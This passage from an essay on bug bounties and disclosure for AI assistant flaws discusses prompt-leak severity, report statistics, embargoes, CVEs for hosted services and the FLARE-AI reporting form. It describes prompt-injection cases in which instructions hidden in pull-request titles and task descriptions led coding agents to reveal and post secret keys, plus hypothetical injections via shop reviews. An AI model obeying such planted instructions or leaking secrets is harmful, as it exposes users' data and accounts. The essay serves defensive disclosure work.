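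The same formula gives the YouTube flaw a score of 4.3, at the lower end of "medium", if a leaked title counts as a low loss of confidentiality, nothing else is lost and the attacker's free account doesn't count as a privilege. On these assumptions, Google had good reason to rate the flaw as minor, but the need to deceive the creator would not have justified dismissing it.

### Three leaked prompts

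Suppose three finders each extract a system prompt from the invented shop's assistant. The first prompt contains only style rules. The second also contains a live key to the parcel-tracking service. The third names a function that takes an order number and a new address and changes the order's delivery address. The shop has no AI rules of its own, so its staff consult Google's 2023 criteria and Microsoft's current rules for Copilot.

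| What the prompt contains | Google's 2023 criteria | Microsoft's Copilot rules |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules | Rejected, since nothing in it is sensitive | Typically no award |
| Live key | Accepted as sensitive information | Typically no award, but case-by-case review allows an exception |
| Address-changing function, name only | Probably rejected | Typically no award |
| Address-changing function, with a working attack on another account | Accepted as a change to a victim's account if the victim could not see the injection | Accepted if Microsoft rates the flaw at least moderate |

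The first finder can't do much to improve her report, but a vendor that rated leaks in themselves as medium severity, such as Alibaba or Baidu, might accept it.

The second finder has to show that the key is real without misusing it. If the rules allow, she could use it once to look up a parcel of her own. Otherwise, she should send it to the shop, which can check it in seconds. The severity of the finding depends on what else the key gives access to. A key that returns only a parcel's location exposes much less than one that returns every customer's home address.

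The third finder's report depends on whether the assistant in one account can change the address on an order placed from another. She can create two accounts to test this. If the change goes through, the server isn't checking who owns the order. This is the same kind of mistake as Meta's, and she should report it as a failure of access control, since the leaked prompt only helped her find it.

If the server refuses, the researcher can try an indirect injection by planting instructions in a product review, then asking the assistant about that product from the account that owns the order. If the assistant changes the delivery address without confirmation, an attacker could redirect a stranger's order. If both tests fail, she has only the name of a function and no evidence that anyone can misuse it.

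### What the platforms' figures show

HackerOne recorded a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection in 2025, while the number of its customers' programmes with AI in scope grew by 270%, to 1,121. If both figures compare the same periods, valid injection reports per programme rose by only about 73%, and much of the growth came from companies opening more products to testing. HackerOne's *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025) puts the growth in valid AI reports of all kinds at 210%, which would mean the number per programme fell slightly.

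HackerOne (2026) reported that valid AI reports had grown by 222% in two years and reports of system prompt leakage by 557%. The percentage alone does not show how many leakage reports there were, since a 557% rise could be from seven to 46 or from 700 to about 4,600. The increase does suggest that many HackerOne customers accept prompt leaks as valid, which Microsoft usually does not, but a valid report does not always earn money.

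These growth rates don't show how many reports the vendors rejected. Google's first-year figure comes closer to a rejection rate, but the five in six reports that led to no change could include duplicates and real flaws that Google chose not to fix.

Language models have also made it easier to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Bugcrowd's triage queue grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely because of poor submissions with thin evidence, before the company tightened its rules in March 2026. Bugcrowd describes many of these submissions as near-copies of a common template. In a prompt-leak report, one model may have invented the extracted prompt and another may have written the argument that it is genuine.

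HackerOne seems to have fared better. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports grew 76% in a year and that the valid share held steady. She takes this as evidence that the increase isn't just noise. But if the valid share held steady, invalid reports also grew 76%, and staff had to read those too.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw both trends within a few months. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, complained of an "explosion in AI slop reports", as Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* recounts. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026 and returned to HackerOne in March. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an account from within the project, reports have since arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and junk is no longer a problem. The end of the bounty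 may have discouraged careless reporters, or their tools may have improved. This experience mainly shows how quickly triage staff's workload can change, since curl isn't an AI assistant.

That workload may explain some of the slow decisions. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. The platform's average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62, but the backlog kept growing. Atlassian took 63 days to triage and reward the Rovo link report and another 183 days to fix the flaw.

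### Reports the public never sees

Published cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all reports. HackerOne's 2025 figures alone draw on more than 580,000 validated vulnerabilities of all kinds. Finders who publish tend to have either a confirmed success or a grievance. Those whose reports are duplicates have little to write about, and those who accept that a prompt was invented have a reason to keep quiet.

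Scope rules can also keep a report from being submitted, so no decision is recorded. According to SecurityWeek, Adversa could not report its Gemini jailbreak to Google because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. Such a case would not appear in any count of rejected reports, although the rules had the same effect as a rejection.

Published accounts of disputes usually give only the finder's version. Vendors seldom explain a rejection in public, and a finder may shorten the vendor's reply or leave out an earlier, weaker report. Of the six cases in the table, three ended in rejection or closure, two in payment and one in silence. Google's first year was much less favourable to finders, as about five in six reports led to no product change.

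## How and when findings are made public

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor usually agree on an embargo, a period in which the finder keeps the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list an embargo among the common elements of a disclosure policy, along with reasonable attempts to notify the vendor, a good-quality report, expected response times, an agreed publication date and a public advisory. The CVE Program doesn't require any particular policy, so the length of the embargo depends on custom and negotiation.

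Finders commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. The finder may grant an extension if the vendor has nearly finished a fix. She may also publish early if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly stops victims from protecting themselves. The vendor normally credits the finder in its advisory.

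Researchers differ in how long they wait before publishing AI flaws. PromptArmor published its attack on Atlassian's assistant Rovo after 74 days, and Adversa published its unfixed Grok attack after 78, while Varonis held back CoSnitch for about eight months. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes a series by Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, who published about one report a day in the first half of August 2025 on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Google's coding agent Jules. Some vendors had fixed the flaws, but others had not done so within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed. A deadline can speed up a slow vendor but can't make it give up a feature its customers want, and Willison thinks that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful.

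The custom of publishing early when attackers are using a flaw is hard to apply to consumer assistants, because usually only the vendor has the logs that would reveal an attack. Microsoft saw injection attempts against coding agents in public repositories, where anyone can read the attacker's text, but a researcher studying an attack that arrives by private email has no comparable evidence.

### When a fix covers only part of the flaw

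An engineer can test whether a newly added permission check works, but blocking an injection's wording or adding a warning to the system prompt only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an instruction planted in a kettle's review makes a shop's assistant add items to customers' baskets, and the shop's fix lowers the attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. A researcher who repeats her test ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. But if 50 customers ask about the kettle, there is about a 64% chance that the attack works on at least one of them.

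Before publishing, the researcher needs to know what the shop changed. If the basket tool now requires the customer's confirmation, she can publish the details with little risk. If the shop only blocked her wording, attackers could rephrase her published prompt to get past the block. In that case, she could report the remaining weakness as a new finding with a shorter deadline.

Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new phrase that gets past a prompt filter would therefore probably not receive a CVE, but a tool that sends a user's mail because a stranger's text told it to could receive one, because the result violates a security policy.

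### CVE entries for services with nothing to install

Most consumer assistants run largely on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once, and users may never learn that it existed. The fix protects them from then on, but they can't tell from it whether someone has already taken their data. The fix may also leave earlier damage in place. For instance, blocking new false entries in Copilot's memory would not by itself delete those an attacker had already planted.

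The CVE system used to leave out many flaws of this kind because its rules excluded vulnerabilities that customers do not control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considered a change to that rule and argued that the change would let people track flaws in cloud services properly and attach important information to them.

The organisation that assigns CVE numbers for a product is often the vendor itself. Under rules the CVE Program introduced in 2024, it should disclose a flaw and assign a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act on it or assess the risk. "Should" marks a recommendation in CVE rules, so a vendor can still decide against an entry, but it can't refuse only because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. Microsoft (2024) pointed out that, because either condition is enough, the rules encourage vendors to create entries for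 serious flaws even when customers have nothing to do.

Microsoft marks such entries with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Google Cloud adopted the same tag when it began assigning CVEs to critical flaws that need no action from customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. That announcement covered Google's cloud products, so the policy may not apply to flaws in its consumer apps.

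Some people want to make these entries compulsory. Each flaw would then have a shared name and a lasting record. A company whose staff used the assistant could ask the vendor how long the exposure lasted, search its own logs and change any passwords the assistant could have read. Researchers could also compare vendors more fairly. At present, a vendor that publishes its flaws can look less secure than one that fixes them silently.

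The main objection is the extra work. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers don't want to spend time on entries that require no action from them, and it lets them filter these out. Filtering removes most of the extra work for customers, but the vendor still has to write the entries.

Flaws in hosted services are also harder to describe. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, notes that users often can't see which version of a hosted product they have, and that nobody may be able to reproduce a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. Unlike an entry for installed software, which tells people which versions to replace, an entry for a hosted assistant may offer little beyond the vendor's own description.

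A reasonable requirement to list flaws in the CVE catalogue would cover those that exposed users' data or let a stranger act through their accounts, but not every prompt that defeats a filter. It would mainly help companies and researchers, because few ordinary users read the catalogue. A notice inside the app would reach more of the people whose mail or chats were at risk.

### Three paid reports without public advisories

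In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and discussing code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. These are developer tools, but the attack has the same structure as attacks on consumer assistants. The agents read text that strangers can write and ran in an environment that also held secret keys.

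Guan attacked Anthropic's agent by putting instructions in the title of a proposed code change. The agent ran a command that revealed the keys and posted them in a comment as if they were a security finding. Google's agent also published its key in a comment. For Copilot, Guan hid the instructions in a part of a task description that GitHub does not display, so a developer who assigned the task to Copilot would have seen only a harmless request.

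The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid for the findings without publishing advisories or assigning CVEs. It argues that people running projects on older versions may never learn of the danger, because vulnerability scanners depend on CVEs. Guan's report, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), quotes some of the companies' replies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* includes Guan's later comments on the fixes.

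| Company | Award | Reply quoted by Guan | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | None | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | The flaw was a "previously identified architectural limitation" | None described, though GitHub was exploring further restrictions |

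Guan's report confirms the payments and gives the amount of Google's award, which The Next Web describes as undisclosed. SecurityWeek lists the same amounts and reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Of the three sources, only The Next Web claims that advisories or CVEs are missing. None of them quotes a company explaining why it published no advisory.

Anthropic changed its documentation, so it is slightly unfair to say that it "kept quiet" about the flaw, but a project's maintainers would have had to notice the new advice themselves. Anthropic also raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with its decision not to publish an advisory.

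Willison's list from August 2025 already includes CVEs for prompt injection attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and the companies could have used the CVE system too. The Next Web therefore goes too far in claiming that no established framework exists for disclosing such flaws. It is still unsettled whether vendors regard an agent that follows malicious instructions in text it reads as defective or as a product with a known limitation.

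Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different instructions, because the agent kept more tools than a code reviewer needs. He had not tried a full bypass. Google's agent also kept all its tools.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft found a similar leak in another Anthropic component, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had kept the secret keys from the tool that runs commands, but the tool that reads files could still open a system file containing them. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026 and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. Microsoft then published an account naming the corrected version, 2.1.128, so that projects could check whether they had it. The disclosure closely followed the usual customs, but the fix again blocked particular files, and the agent still had access to both hostile text and secrets.

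Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports further attacks that August by the security company Novee on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic issued several patches before assigning CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 and changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended. Anthropic's repeated patches support Guan's criticism of fixes that block one attack route at a time, but the CVE shows that the company sometimes publicly records flaws in its agents.

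### One weakness in several companies' products

Guan and Novee each used one attack pattern against three companies. A finder in this position has to set a publication date that suits all three. If one company publishes its fix early, attackers can try the technique on the others, but waiting for the slowest company leaves users of all the products uninformed.

Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several vendors that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most vendors had not fixed the flaw at that time.

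Products that share a model can also share its weaknesses. Willison notes that Jules runs on Gemini and inherits one of its weaknesses: Gemini can follow instructions written in characters that people can't see. Google can change either product. If the invented shop rents its model from another company, it can remove invisible characters and require confirmation before the basket tool runs, but it can't retrain the model. The provider can, but may not know which tools the shop has connected.

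The researcher should report the complete attack to the shop and send the provider a smaller example that omits the shop's private details. If she tells only the shop, other apps built on the same model may stay vulnerable. If she tells only the provider, the shop may leave its basket unprotected while it waits for a better model. A new model from the provider may also make the old attack work again, so the shop has to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

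### FLARE-AI and the proposals before it

Longpre and colleagues met AI researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers and did not know where to report them. These researchers often had to fill in several forms, each with different questions. The team compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

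Of the 12 reporting systems, nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields and the MITRE ATLAS form had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no separate fields for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers need these details to find the fault. Only two asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, information that recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

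The figure of eight is a poor indicator of how often companies share reports in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw.

Their proposed system, FLARE-AI, prepares one report for several recipients:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs her to the proper authorities and does not take the report.
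2. The form displays only the questions relevant to her case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The software produces a structured file that other organisations' systems can read. It uses the name of the affected model to suggest developers, security coordinators and incident databases that should receive the report.
4. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the software sends the report to them. She can also download it and send it herself.

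The researcher who planted the kettle review could use FLARE-AI to notify the model's provider and a security coordinator. She might still have to contact the shop separately, because FLARE-AI sends reports mainly to AI developers and organisations that handle AI flaws.

During the consultation, security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing answer options, which the team corrected. These sessions don't show that vendors fix flaws faster when reports arrive through FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting, triage and coordination to later research. An easier form might slow triage if it sent weak reports to more companies.

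Wider distribution also gives more people a chance to leak a flaw before anyone fixes it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, so attackers would have no single collection to steal, but this doesn't protect the copies that recipients hold.

FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other researchers about flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues summarise its proposals as standardised reporting, legal protection for researchers and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. The proposals cover more than security flaws, and FLARE-AI also accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not an attacker could use it.

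*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a relay could work, with a coordination centre tagging each report and organisations subscribing to the tags that concern them. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports with consequences for cybersecurity. Like FLARE-AI, this would help a report reach the right people, but it would not require them to fix anything.

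### What safe harbour protects

A finder may break a product's terms of use, or even the law, by testing its security. A safe harbour protects the finder from legal action by the vendor, but usually only within the programme's scope, so a policy that excludes jailbreaks may not protect someone who tests for them. More than one-third of AI vendors have no reporting channel, and they are unlikely to offer a safe harbour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending safe harbour to everyone who tests AI systems in good faith under an agreed protocol.

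Even a generous safe harbour can't waive the rights of the shop's customers, stop a public prosecutor, or make it legal to possess prohibited material. Longpre and colleagues warn that even submitting evidence that an image generator produced child sexual abuse material may be a crime, and few reporting systems give guidance on this.

Indirect injection makes it harder to keep a test from affecting other people. A researcher who plants a review on a live product page may intend it only for her second account, but any customer's assistant can read it. She could limit the instructions to her own account name, but a model may ignore that condition. It would be safer to ask the shop for a test product that no other customer can see.

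If a researcher testing a shop's AI feature sees another customer's order, she should stop, keep only the evidence the report needs and tell the shop. Opening more orders to show how many are exposed would violate more customers' privacy, and she could lose the protection the shop offers researchers. The shop can use its own records to measure the full extent of the exposure.

### What a finder can do after a rejection

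GitHub first closed Guan's Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own code, which contained a filter meant to keep those keys from the agent, so the attack had bypassed a deliberate protection. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. According to ThreatCluster's repost of his account, GitHub said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

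A finder without such evidence has other options:

- She can report the flaw to another company that is able to fix part of it, such as the maker of the model or of a plugin.
- She can ask a coordinator to contact the vendor. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software flaws and accepts reports about any company's AI system.
- She can request a CVE from another organisation that is entitled to assign one. A vendor that assigns its own numbers normally has the first opportunity, but under the CVE Program's rules it gives this up if it accepts requests only on terms that would obstruct a public entry.
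- She can tell the vendor when she intends to publish and offer to include its reply.

If a vendor has described a reported behaviour as intended or harmless, the researcher should still check whether the programme's terms require the vendor's consent before she publishes. If they do, she could lose a reward or the safe harbour by publishing without it. She can ask for permission in writing and point out how the vendor described the behaviour. The vendor then has little reason to insist on secrecy, though its terms may still apply.

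### Publishing unfixed attacks and extracted prompts

PromptArmor says it published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* while Rovo was still vulnerable to inform users of the risks. This helped administrators who had relied on turning off web search, since they now knew to limit what Rovo could read. Publication can also pressure vendors. xAI seems to have changed Grok within two days of Embrace The Red's post.

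The argument against publishing a flaw is that attackers learn about it too. Prompt injections can be especially easy to reuse, since someone with no technical skill may be able to copy the text into a message. If the vendor is close to a fix on its own servers, a short delay does users little harm and may protect all of them. Waiting is harder to justify if the vendor has been silent for months, especially if users can protect themselves by disconnecting an account or avoiding a feature.

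Finders can make publication safer by describing the attack without its working text, as Adversa did for Grok. Users need to know which product is affected, what data it can expose and what they can switch off, but they don't need the text itself. A capable attacker could probably write a new version from the description, so leaving out the text mainly stops casual copying. It also prevents readers from checking the claim, but the finder could give the full text privately to an independent researcher and publish that person's result.

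An extracted system prompt is usually less dangerous than a working attack, and the public may have a good reason to read it. For example, Grok's instruction to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump affected what people learned from the assistant. Other researchers can also compare a published prompt with their own extractions. Some vendors publish their chat assistants' prompts themselves, so such a product evidently doesn't need a secret prompt to run safely.

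An extracted prompt may be partly invented, and publishing it could attribute a rule to a company that never wrote it. It may also contain a working key or a developer's personal details, or be most of what a small developer has to sell. For a large company's own assistant, a finder can reasonably publish the text after removing any secrets, if she explains how she obtained it and how consistently the assistant returned it. For a small developer's app, it is fairer to describe the problem and quote only the lines that affect users.
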